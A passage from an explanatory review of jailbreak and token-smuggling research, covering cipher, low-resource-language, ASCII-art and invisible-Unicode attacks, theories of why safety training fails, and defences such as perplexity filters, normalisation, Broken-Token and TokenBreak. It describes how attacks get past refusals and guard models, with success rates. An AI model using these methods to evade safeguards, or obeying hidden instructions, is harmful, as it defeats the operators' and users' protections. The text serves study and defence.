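| Caesar | Moves each letter three places, so "pineapple" becomes "slqhdssoh" | 0% | 94% | 73.4% |
| ASCII | Replaces each letter with its number in a standard table | 48% | 100% | 68.3% |

ASCII was the most effective English code over all eleven topics, producing unsafe replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo 23.7% of the time and from GPT-4 72.1% of the time.

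The ASCII code worked well only when combined with unsafe samples. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the unsafe samples in plain English, with no mention of a code, 1% of its replies were unsafe, and when they kept the code but made the samples harmless, the rate was 2%. Together, the code and the unsafe samples produced the 68.3% in the table. The unsafe samples mattered less with Morse code and the Caesar cipher, where 39.7% and 25.6% of replies were still unsafe when the samples were harmless.

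In another version, the researchers told GPT-4 that the conversation would be in code but wrote everything in plain English, and got unsafe replies to 70.9% of the questions about crime. This is not token smuggling, since nothing was hidden from a blocklist. The high rates for the real ciphers may therefore be due as much to the role the prompt gave GPT-4 as to the unreadable text.

In the same kind of test, Claude 2 gave usable replies in ASCII code 96% of the time, and none of them was unsafe. The attack can therefore fail even when the model is able to decode the question.

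Base64 had already become much less useful. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) sent 520 harmful requests in Base64 to the same version of GPT-4 that Yuan and colleagues used, and only one succeeded. They suspected that OpenAI had taken measures against Base64, because it had been among the most successful methods in an earlier study. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the questions differed and Yong's team did not include sample exchanges in its prompts, but they suggest that a model can refuse harmful requests in one code and still answer them in another.

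### Languages with little safety data

Translation also changes a message's words without hiding its meaning. The grocer's blocklist would miss "ananas", the French and German word for pineapple. But translating forbidden requests into a major language did little to get them past GPT-4, because its safety training carried over fairly well to those languages.

Yong and colleagues tested this in October 2023. They used Google Translate to translate the 520 requests into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back into English. People labelled each reply as a success for the attacker, a refusal or unclear. Just under 1% of the requests succeeded in English, 0.6% in Italian, 2.7% in Mandarin and 6.5% in Hindi.

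The rates were far higher for languages with little text online: 53.1% for Zulu, 43.1% for Scots Gaelic, 28.9% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani. The researchers' headline figure of 79% counts a request as a success if it worked in any of these four languages, so it measures how often an attacker who tries all four would succeed. The same calculation gave 21.9% for four languages with a moderate amount of text, such as Thai and Ukrainian, and 11% for four major ones.

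GPT-4 sometimes misinterpreted the requests. About two thirds of its replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because it named the language or translated the question instead of answering. It sometimes treated a request for a computer script as one about the script of a play. Machine translation may have caused some of these errors, but the researchers did not investigate how many. They reported the weakness to OpenAI before publishing.

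In one respect this method is more worrying than a cipher, because ordinary speakers of these languages also get the weaker safeguards. According to Yong and colleagues, about 1.2 billion people speak languages with little online text.

### Pictures made of characters

ASCII art is pictures and large letters drawn with ordinary keyboard characters. A customer could draw the word "pineapple" in asterisks. The blocklist would miss the word because the message would contain only asterisks and spaces, and the model would have to recognise the letters from their arrangement.

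In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) first tested whether models could recognise characters drawn as ASCII art. They showed five model families 8,424 single letters and digits drawn this way. The best model, GPT-4, recognised only about 25%. For sequences of two to four characters, the best result was 3.3%.

They then replaced the sensitive word in each of 50 harmful requests with such a drawing. An attempt counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the reply the highest score for harm. When the researchers could try several styles of lettering, the attack succeeded on average 52% of the time, compared with 1% for undisguised requests. Its success rate ranged from 20% on Llama 2 to 78% on GPT-3.5.

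Jiang and colleagues explain that a model that can barely read the drawings can still answer because it can infer the missing word from the rest of the request. In the grocer's case, a question about how to cut the crown and spiky skin off a fruit would reveal the word even if the model couldn't read the asterisks.

Training a model to read the drawings better might even help it refuse, but the evidence is weak. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on part of their collection, its recognition of single characters rose from about 10% to 72%, and the success rate of the attack, using one style of lettering, fell from 72% to 64%. On 50 requests, that drop is only four replies, so it could easily be due to chance.

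### Invisible characters

Some Unicode characters are invisible on screen. One group, the tag characters, was originally used to label the language of a text. They no longer officially serve that purpose, but they remain valid characters. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that no mainstream chat program has a font that displays them, but a tokenizer converts them into tokens like any other text. If the grocer's staff read the customer's messages, they might see an ordinary question about juice and miss the hidden text.

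Tag characters also deceive people, whereas the other disguises mainly target filters. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* compared eight ways to hide instructions in the descriptions of tools that a model can use, which is a form of indirect injection. Only the tag characters escaped a human reviewer. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) credits a researcher named Rehberger with an earlier demonstration in which tag characters carried hidden instructions into Microsoft's Copilot assistant and let an attacker extract data.

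*Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related weakness involving variation selectors, 256 invisible characters that normally adjust the appearance of the character before them. They have no visible effect after an ordinary letter, but tokenizers usually convert each one into several tokens. Two messages can therefore look identical but reach the model as different token sequences, and the study's jailbreaks rely on this difference.

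### Stronger models and weaker answers

More capable models made many of these attacks possible. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced no usable replies in Morse or the Caesar cipher, so attackers could not use either code to get harmful information out of it. GPT-4 could use both, and its safety training had not kept up with that ability. Of the six other models Yuan and colleagues tried, none could hold a conversation in the Caesar cipher, and only Claude 2 could do so in ASCII code. Similarly, a model that does not know a language such as Zulu cannot give a harmful answer in it.

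But a disguise can also make the answer worse. The model has to decode the question, work out the answer and perhaps encode it again, and it may make mistakes at each stage. In 2024, Souly and colleagues measured the loss of quality from jailbreaks in general with StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden questions and an automatic judge. The judge gives each reply a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

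"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. If the shop assistant gives a garbled pineapple recipe that rates 0.25 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing, the response scores 0.25. A judge that only looks for refusals would count it as a complete success.

A low score could mean that the model held back or was confused, so the researchers designed two experiments to separate these causes. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreak methods to the forbidden questions and sent the resulting prompts to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Dolphin would answer the questions even without a jailbreak, so any fall in quality had to come from the jailbreak. In the second, they applied the same methods to 171 harmless exam questions and sent those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that best prevented refusals in other models tended to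 produce worse answers.

This is a tendency across all 37 methods, many of which involve no encoding. Souly and colleagues had the impression that unusual encodings often reduced the model's abilities, but they did not measure this separately. Two methods that used another language model to rephrase the request in ordinary language worked well and still produced useful answers.

They also retried a dangerous request in Scots Gaelic that Yong and colleagues had reported as a success. GPT-4 did not refuse, but all three of its replies were too vague to be useful. A pineapple recipe that vague would tell the cook to choose some ingredients, prepare them and check the result. Yong and colleagues had counted any reply that engaged with the request, so their 43.1% for Scots Gaelic shows how often GPT-4 failed to refuse and probably overstates how often it gave real help. There is a similar gap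 in ArtPrompt, where GPT-4 refused only 2% of the requests with drawings, but just 32% of its replies received the top score for harm.

A model that struggles to decode a request answers it poorly, so better decoding could make the same encoding more dangerous unless safety training also improves. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues could not get GPT-4 to use alphabets they had invented, even with more than ten examples. In the preprint *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) claims that newer models can learn an unfamiliar cipher within a conversation and that their refusals then weaken or disappear, whereas older models produced only gibberish.

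## Explanations of the gaps, 2023–2025

The early attacks looked unrelated, and developers blocked many of them one at a time. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that most of these attacks exploit two weaknesses in how developers train models. If they are right, blocking one attack leaves the underlying weakness open to other attacks.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

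A chatbot's training has several goals. In pretraining, the main training on a huge body of text, the model learns to continue text plausibly. It then learns to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. Wei and colleagues call this weakness competing objectives.

In one of their attacks, the user asks the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. A customer of the online grocer might ask the shop assistant to begin by promising to tell all about the spiky fruit. Asking for such a phrase is harmless, and training discourages the model from refusing harmless requests. Once the phrase is there, a refusal would be an odd continuation, since people rarely refuse right after agreeing enthusiastically. GPT-4 complied with seven of 32 harmful requests under this attack, but with only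 two when the researchers replaced the phrase with "Hello!". Another attack bans the words that refusals usually contain. It succeeded on eight requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies.

The other weakness is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training covers less than pretraining does. GPT-4 could follow instructions written in Base64, but its safety training probably didn't include examples of refusing Base64 requests. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 complied 34% of the time. The rate fell to 9% with only the request encoded and 6% with only the reply encoded. Wei and colleagues concluded from the effect of encoding the reply that the reply's opening helps determine whether the model refuses. The cheerful phrase also exploits this.

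The researchers tried 30 methods, including a control with no attack, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The 32 requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the developers had already worked on making their models refuse requests like them. The researchers read every reply and counted the attack as successful if the reply was on topic. The table shows some of the success rates.

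| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Base64 request and reply | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| A combination of several simple attacks | 94% | 81% | – |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The combination did about as well on 317 requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing their attacks, succeeding on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. The last row of the table describes an attacker who tries all 28 methods on each request. The researchers did not grade the quality of the replies, so the rates may overstate how much the replies would help an attacker, as Souly and colleagues later found for jailbreaks in general.

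Training a model against one pattern of attack can block that pattern. Anthropic had apparently taught Claude to refuse harmful role play, and role-play attacks on it had a 0% success rate. Claude even refused a harmless role-play request, but it remained vulnerable to the other methods.

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted Base64 for a different reason. It couldn't read the encoding well enough, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. GPT-4's ability to read Base64 therefore made it vulnerable to requests written that way, as its ability to read ciphers did in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Wei and colleagues expected larger models to keep acquiring such skills and argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a guard model that can't decode Base64 can't recognise a forbidden request written in it.

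Wei and colleagues did not expect making models larger to resolve competing objectives either, because the conflict is part of the training goal. The method behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds, rewards the model for staying close to its pretrained behaviour while it learns to be safe. They suggested that developers might have to bring human values into pretraining.

The evidence for the two causes is indirect, since the researchers could not inspect the models or their training data. Their ideas helped them design new attacks that worked, and the comparisons with "Hello!" and the reversed rules strengthen the explanation. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) called the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement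 Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to combined attacks. A model may resist each technique alone, but the combination may be unlike anything in its safety training.

### The two causes in the three attacks

Wei and colleagues class token smuggling as a case of mismatched generalisation. But it also relies on the gap between what the model can interpret and what the blocklist can detect, which exists however well the developer has trained the model.

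Direct prompt injection fits the competing-objectives explanation better. The shop assistant should follow the grocer's rules and help customers, and a customer who claims to have the manager's permission makes these aims appear to conflict. This example is not a jailbreak, and the developer's safety training has little to do with it.

*Jailbroken* left attacks over several messages as an open question, though both causes could apply to them. After three helpful answers about tropical fruit, a fourth is the natural continuation, just as a helpful answer is after the cheerful phrase. And if safety training consists mostly of single requests, it may not prepare a model for long conversations.

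One attack can also involve both causes. For example, the cipher prompts of Yuan and colleagues combined unfamiliar text with a role for GPT-4 to play.

### Safety training that acts on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins and has much less effect on what follows. They called this shallow safety alignment.

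A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose a harmful reply starts with "Sure", which has a probability of 0.001, and the rest follows with a probability of 0.9. The model looks safe because the whole reply has a probability of only 0.0009. But if an attacker can make the reply start with "Sure", the rest still follows with a probability of 0.9.

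Qi and colleagues first looked at how refusals begin. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open models, Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

They then tested the versions of these models without safety training, starting each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Pretraining alone had taught the models that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its apparent effect by making a few opening words more likely.

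To check this, the researchers compared each model's token-by-token predictions before and after safety training on a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Anyone who runs an open model can set the start of a reply this way, but someone who can only type prompts has to get the model to write the opening itself, as in the attack with the cheerful phrase.

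Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then stop to refuse. In reinforcement learning, where the model writes replies and receives scores for them, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training in recovering from one.

To provide that practice, they wrote 256 "safety recovery" examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases the refusal came at once, and in the other half it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, which broke off abruptly. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat on these examples, mixed with ordinary questions and the model's original answers to preserve its usefulness.

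| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-generated text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the randomness of the replies | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred its answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But the added text still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests, and the remedy did not stop people from retraining the model on harmful examples. The researchers tested the remedy on one small model, which showed that deeper safety training is possible but not how well it works on a large commercial system.

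Later studies support the general idea. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of safety training reduced the likelihood of harmful text throughout the reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its average effect was 2.7 times that of a standard method on three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activity and found that signs of harm became clearer as a harmful reply grew longer. These signs appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the role marker that normally opens the assistant's message. A model can therefore continue a harmful reply even when it contains the information it needs to stop.

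### The model as a mixture of good and bad

A stronger claim is that no amount of such training can make a model safe against every prompt. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved a version of this claim for a simplified description of a language model.

They treat the model as a mixture of two text generators. One behaves badly and has a small weight *a*, and the other behaves well and has the remaining weight, 1 − *a*. With no prompt, the model produces text from the bad component with probability *a*. A prompt changes the weights, because text that is more typical of the bad component is evidence that the bad component is at work. If the prompt is *L* times likelier under the bad component than under the good one, the new weight of the bad component is

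*aL* / (*aL* + 1 − *a*)

Suppose a shop assistant's bad component, which ignores the grocer's rules, has a weight of 0.001. Each sentence a customer writes is ten times more likely under this component, so *L* is 10 after one sentence, 100 after two, and so on.

| Sentences | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 90.9% |
| 5 | 99.0% |

More safety training might reduce the starting weight by a factor of a thousand, to one in a million. Since each sentence multiplies the odds by ten, the customer would need only three more sentences to offset this.

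The main theorem turns this into a bound. A prompt exists that brings the model's average behaviour within a distance ε of the bad component's level, and its length in sentences is at most about

(log(1/*a*) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

Here β measures how strongly a typical sentence favours the bad component, and in the grocer's case it is log 10, or about 2.3. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 4.6, so five sentences are enough.

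Further theorems show that common precautions lengthen the attack but don't make it impossible. A protective system prompt makes the attacker write more, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals also work against the attacker, because they become part of the text and are more likely under the good component. A refusal that is ten times more likely under the good component cancels an attacker's sentence that is ten times more likely under the bad one. Generating several replies and choosing the best-behaved one lengthens the attack only slightly.

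The researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody knows how to extract a bad component from a real model, so they trained a copy to express disagreeable views and prompted the original model with the copy's sentences. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to the length the theory predicted, and a standard protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Across their experiments with Llama models, they estimated that the bad component's starting weight was below one in 60 million, but a single sentence raised the odds of bad behaviour by a factor of about 150 or more.

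### How far the theorem reaches

The mixture is a weak assumption, because one can split any probability distribution into a better and a worse part. The theorem needs two stronger conditions. The bad component must stay bad after every possible prompt, and it must remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. In the grocer's example, the customer's fourth sentence must favour the bad component as strongly as the first. If later sentences mostly repeat what earlier ones revealed, the bad component's weight grows more slowly and might level off.

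A nonzero chance of a forbidden reply isn't enough on its own, because a model might produce such a reply once in a billion tries by accident, without having any consistent bad component that a prompt could bring out. The experiment with disagreeable views supports the assumptions for one kind of attitude, but it is weaker evidence about dangerous technical instructions, which depend on knowledge as well as attitude.

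The theorem also proves only that a suitable prompt exists, and an outside attacker would still lack the component needed to write it. Training a substitute for that component worked for Llama 2, whose weights are public. Wolf and colleagues also score only the next sentence, but a model might begin badly and then recover, as Qi and colleagues trained theirs to do.

Finally, the theorem describes a model whose parameters are fixed and whose behaviour only text can influence. It does not account for outside filters. A guard model that recognised the customer's first hostile sentence could end the conversation while the bad component's weight was still about 1%.

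### Text that a filter cannot decode

Filters also have limits. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered a filter that reads only the model's reply and judges its meaning. They assumed that the model can apply any reversible encoding the user describes, and that a forbidden message is still forbidden when encoded if the user can decode it.

Suppose the grocer's output filter permits the sentence "Apples are in season" and forbids "Pineapples cost two pounds". The customer and the assistant could use a code in which the permitted sentence stands for the forbidden one. The reply alone doesn't show whether the customer has such a code, so the filter would have to block the sentence about apples to guarantee that the price doesn't get through. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence, so a filter that never lets forbidden information through must block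 everything.

This proves that an output filter can't be guaranteed to catch every code. It doesn't show that most attacks get through, because a real model makes mistakes when it applies an elaborate code and the user has to explain the code somewhere. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result does not cover a filter that checks the request and the reply together. Such a filter could detect the user's instructions for encoding the answer.

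Their argument about request filters resembles the one Kang and colleagues made about complex prompts, but it relies on a theorem from the 1950s that no general method can determine what every possible program will do. Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and a filter can refuse any program or code it doesn't understand.

That policy causes more false positives. The grocer's filter might block a customer who pastes in a long order number or writes in a language the filter handles badly. At the extreme, the grocer could allow only replies from an approved list, which would make the assistant safer but much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues also warned that users can combine harmless replies into something harmful, and recommended controls from computer security, such as monitoring users and restricting what untrusted input can affect.

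### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter has to be fast and inexpensive to run, so it usually has far less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can be enough to defeat the filter. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

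In one such puzzle, the goal is to find the result of squaring a number many times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number *n* at each step. For example, starting at 2 and squaring ten times with *n* = 77 gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut and compute 2⁴ instead. Anyone else has to do the ten squarings in order, and extra computers don't help. In a real puzzle, *n* is so large that nobody can factor it in a reasonable time, and the number of squarings is enormous.

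In the proof, the attacker encrypts a forbidden request so that the puzzle's answer is the key. The result looks like a string of random numbers. Text generators use random numbers to choose words, so the attacker can use this string instead to generate an innocent-looking message, such as a customer's question about apples, whose exact wording carries the request. The model recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish the message from an innocent one.

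The theorem assumes that such puzzles are slow to solve, which cryptographers widely accept but have not proved. It also concerns a model that the researchers designed to search its input for hidden puzzles, which they admit is contrived and which ordinary chatbots don't do. The theorem therefore shows that no fast input filter can protect every possible model, not that every filter on every model will fail. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the proof, but the article also reports that other researchers got forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots by exploiting the same difference in ability between filter and model.

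Several defences fall outside the theorem. A filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the puzzle, though it would take a lot of computation, and the developer would have to make sure the filter itself was trustworthy. The theorem also does not cover safeguards that examine the model's internal activity. It applies only to filters that let nearly all innocent requests through, so a filter that rejects many of them is not covered either. If the grocer accepted only product names from a short list, customers would have too little choice of words to hide a request.

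Another defence is to filter the model's replies. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can fail too, but only where the harm is hard to judge, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain kinds of client. Where harm is easy to recognise, they call output filters "trivial to construct". The price of a pineapple is easy to recognise in plain English, so the grocer could block it in the reply even after missing a hidden request. If the reply is encoded, the grocer faces the problem that Glukhov and colleagues described and may have to block whatever the filter can't read.

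NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a broader proof in June 2026. Its scientist Apostol Vassilev adapted Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of finite sets of axioms to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't provide a method for finding a prompt that works. Vassilev therefore advises developers to keep looking for weaknesses, update their guardrails and limit the damage from successful attacks, so that finding a new attack takes more resources than attackers have.

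## Filters against disguised text, 2023–2026

The impossibility results rule out a filter that stops every disguise, but not one that stops most of them. Since 2023, researchers have tried to build such filters. Many of their designs rely on disguised text looking different from ordinary writing.

### Rejecting, paraphrasing and re-cutting

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested several simple defences against an attack by Zou and colleagues, a program that searches for 20 tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model doesn't refuse it. The added text is usually gibberish, and they did not test encoded words, so the results apply to ciphers only by analogy.

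One of the defences rejects text with high perplexity, which is a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens,

log(perplexity) = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token given the earlier tokens)

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and if the probability is one in 10,000, the perplexity is 10,000. The filter blocks messages whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. A stricter version checks ten tokens at a time, so that a short stretch of gibberish can't go unnoticed in a long ordinary message.

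Jain and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let through a set of plainly worded harmful requests. Almost none of these requests passed once the gibberish was added. But the filter also blocked an average of 6% of ordinary instructions across five small models, and the stricter version blocked 9%. They considered it untenable to block one in ten harmless requests, and suggested passing suspicious messages to another defence instead of rejecting them.

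They also changed the attack program to favour more predictable text. Most of the new strings passed the basic filter, but only about a fifth passed the stricter one, and favouring predictable text more strongly made the attack useless. A person writing an attack by hand doesn't have this difficulty. The customer who invents a manager's permission writes fluent English, which has low perplexity.

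In another defence, a second model paraphrases each message before the main model reads it. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the paraphraser, the attack's success rate against Vicuna, a small open model, fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. The quality of answers to ordinary questions dropped by 10% to 15%, partly because the paraphraser sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it.

Paraphrasing could also expose a disguised word. If the grocer's paraphraser replaces "the fruit AB" with "pineapple", the blocklist will match it. But the paraphraser is also a language model, so an attacker can target it. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as a paraphraser and found an input that made it reproduce ten tokens of gibberish exactly, though they needed access to the model's internals.

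The third defence, retokenization, keeps the text the same but splits it into different tokens. For example, the tokenizer might split "studying" into "study" and "ing" even if it has a single token for the word. The researchers hoped this would disrupt the gibberish, which depends on exact tokens, while ordinary text stayed readable. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna but rose from 70% to 78% on another model, Falcon. Vicuna's answers to ordinary questions also became somewhat worse.

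Retokenization also made Vicuna more likely to comply with harmful requests. Even with no attack, it complied with 11% of them when they were split into unusual tokens, compared with 6% normally. Jain and colleagues concluded that models are good at refusing properly tokenized requests but less good when the tokenization changes. Other researchers later exploited this weakness in an attack.

### Normalisation and decoding

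Normalisation converts text to a standard form before a filter reads it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a typical sequence of steps, used in a detector of AI-written text. The program replaces look-alike letters, converts curly quotation marks and unusual dashes to plain ones, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces. Look-alike letters need a separate replacement table because Unicode's standard conversions do not change them.

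These steps turn a "pineapple" containing a Cyrillic letter and an invisible character back into an ordinary "pineapple", which the grocer's blocklist matches. The program should clean messages when the filter is in use, but not the examples used to train the filter. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, cleaning the training text removed disguises that the detector could have learned from.

Normalisation can also damage legitimate text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* warns that deleting every invisible character would break some Indian scripts and some emoji, which use such characters to join their parts. It recommends removing only the patterns that hidden messages use. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) recommends cleaning web pages before a model reads them, but notes that this may make searches miss relevant material.

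*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) advises comparing each message before and after normalisation and raising an alert if control or formatting characters have disappeared. It also recommends checking that the filter and the model tokenize these characters in the same way, since otherwise the filter may approve something different from what the model receives.

A filter needs a separate decoder for each code used to disguise text. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of a payment protocol for AI agents, reports that one scanner recognised Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, invisible characters and text in six languages other than English. It missed instructions in Base64 and in the code that web addresses use for special characters, and it only partly caught words split across several fields. The paper suggests adding the missing decoders.

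One round of decoding may not be enough. If the customer encodes "pineapple" in Base64 twice, the first decoding gives cGluZWFwcGxl, which still isn't on the blocklist. The filter has to keep decoding, and check the text each time, until nothing changes. It also has to avoid mistaking ordinary words for encoded text. The word "milk", for example, is valid Base64 but decodes to three meaningless bytes.

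However many decoders the grocer installs, a customer can use a code that none of them covers. A filter can't try all of the about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet, although statistical methods can break such ciphers in long messages. The customer can also define a code within the message, for example by writing that A stands for "pine" and B for "apple". To decode it, a filter would have to understand the definition, which requires much of the model's own ability.

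Normalisation can fail even against added spaces. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, disguised harmful requests to five small open models and then normalised the text. This restored 60% to 100% of the refusals when the disguise was unusual capitals or digits in place of letters. When the disguise was spaces inside words, normalisation restored none in four of the five models.

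If the grocer's blocklist ignored spaces to catch forbidden words that had been split up, it would also block a customer's request for "alpine apples", which contains "pineapple" once the space is removed.

### Counting characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, October 2025) proposed a filter that detects encoded text without requiring knowledge of the code. It relies on byte-pair encoding, the method behind most large language models' tokenizers. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large collection of text. Common words end up as one or two long tokens. Text in a cipher contains few common sequences, so the tokenizer splits it into many short tokens.

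The filter divides the number of characters in a message by the number of tokens. In the researchers' example, 613 characters of a speech by Martin Luther King took 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher, the same passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The calculation takes almost no extra computation because the system has to tokenize the message anyway.

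Zychlinski and Kainan of the software company JFrog collected about 20,000 English prompts. They disguised each one in five ways: Base64, binary code, a Caesar cipher, reversed spelling, and digits in place of letters. For each of four tokenizers, they chose the threshold that best separated ordinary prompts from disguised ones.

| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy over all prompts |
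|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% |

These figures combine missed disguises with false positives, but the detailed results allow a rough estimate of the false positives. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter was 99.6% accurate at distinguishing each of four disguises from the ordinary prompts. The matching scores suggest that almost all the errors were the same ordinary prompts, wrongly marked as disguised. Since half the texts in each comparison were ordinary, the filter would have wrongly marked about 0.8% of the ordinary prompts. At that rate, if the grocer received 10,000 harmless messages a day, the filter would block about 80 of them.

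The rate could be higher outside this collection, because the researchers chose the thresholds and measured accuracy on the same English prompts. Like disguised text, Chinese and Arabic have few characters per token, so the filter misclassified them as disguised. To recognise these scripts, Zychlinski and Kainan added the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model trained mainly on English. This tokenizer often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. They did not test disguised text in these scripts.

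They did not test program code either, although its many symbols and invented names may split into short tokens. Languages that use the Latin alphabet but are rare in a tokenizer's training text could cause the same problem. Customers who write in languages such as Zulu are therefore the most likely to suffer, and safety training already works less well for them.

The filter can work on texts as short as about three tokens, so it can also move through a message and check a few tokens at a time. This reveals a ciphered word inside an ordinary sentence, but any product code or unusual name can also cause a false alarm. It does not help against disguises made of common words, such as a word split into "pine" and "apple", or a code in which "Apples are in season" stands for a forbidden sentence.

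Zychlinski and Kainan also compared their measure with perplexity on three small models. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate disguised text from ordinary text, but the two measures together did.

### TokenBreak and the tokenizers of guard models

A guard model has its own tokenizer, which may split text differently from the main model's. In June 2025, Schulz, Yeung and Evans of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, showed in *TokenBreak* that an attacker can exploit this difference. Small changes in spelling can make a guard model misjudge a message that a person or a larger model still understands.

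One study tested nine small classifiers, three each for detecting prompt injection, spam and abusive language. Within each group, one classifier used byte-pair encoding, one used WordPiece and one used Unigram. Byte-pair encoding and WordPiece both build up a word's tokens from left to right, so a small misspelling can change how the rest of the word is split and remove the token that the guard model has learned to recognise. Unigram compares different ways of splitting the whole word and picks the most probable one, which often keeps that token intact.

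The researchers gave each classifier 1,000 unwanted messages. The table shows the share of initially caught messages that each classifier missed after the changes. The second figure in each pair is the rate with their remedy.

| Guard model's task | Byte-pair encoding | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.1%, then 0% | 11.9%, then 0.2% | 0% |
| Spam | 4.3%, then 4.1% | 78.9%, then 29.7% | 0% |
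| Abusive language | 25.3%, then 18.9% | 76.1%, then 22.9% | 0% |

The remedy splits the text with a Unigram tokenizer, then maps the pieces to the guard model's own tokens, so the guard doesn't need retraining. It reduced the attack's average success rate across the six vulnerable classifiers from 33.1% to 12.6%.

The nine classifiers also differed in design and training, so it is unclear from the first set of results how much of the difference is due to the tokenizer. The results with the remedy are better evidence of the tokenizer's effect, because the remedy changes only how the text is split into tokens.

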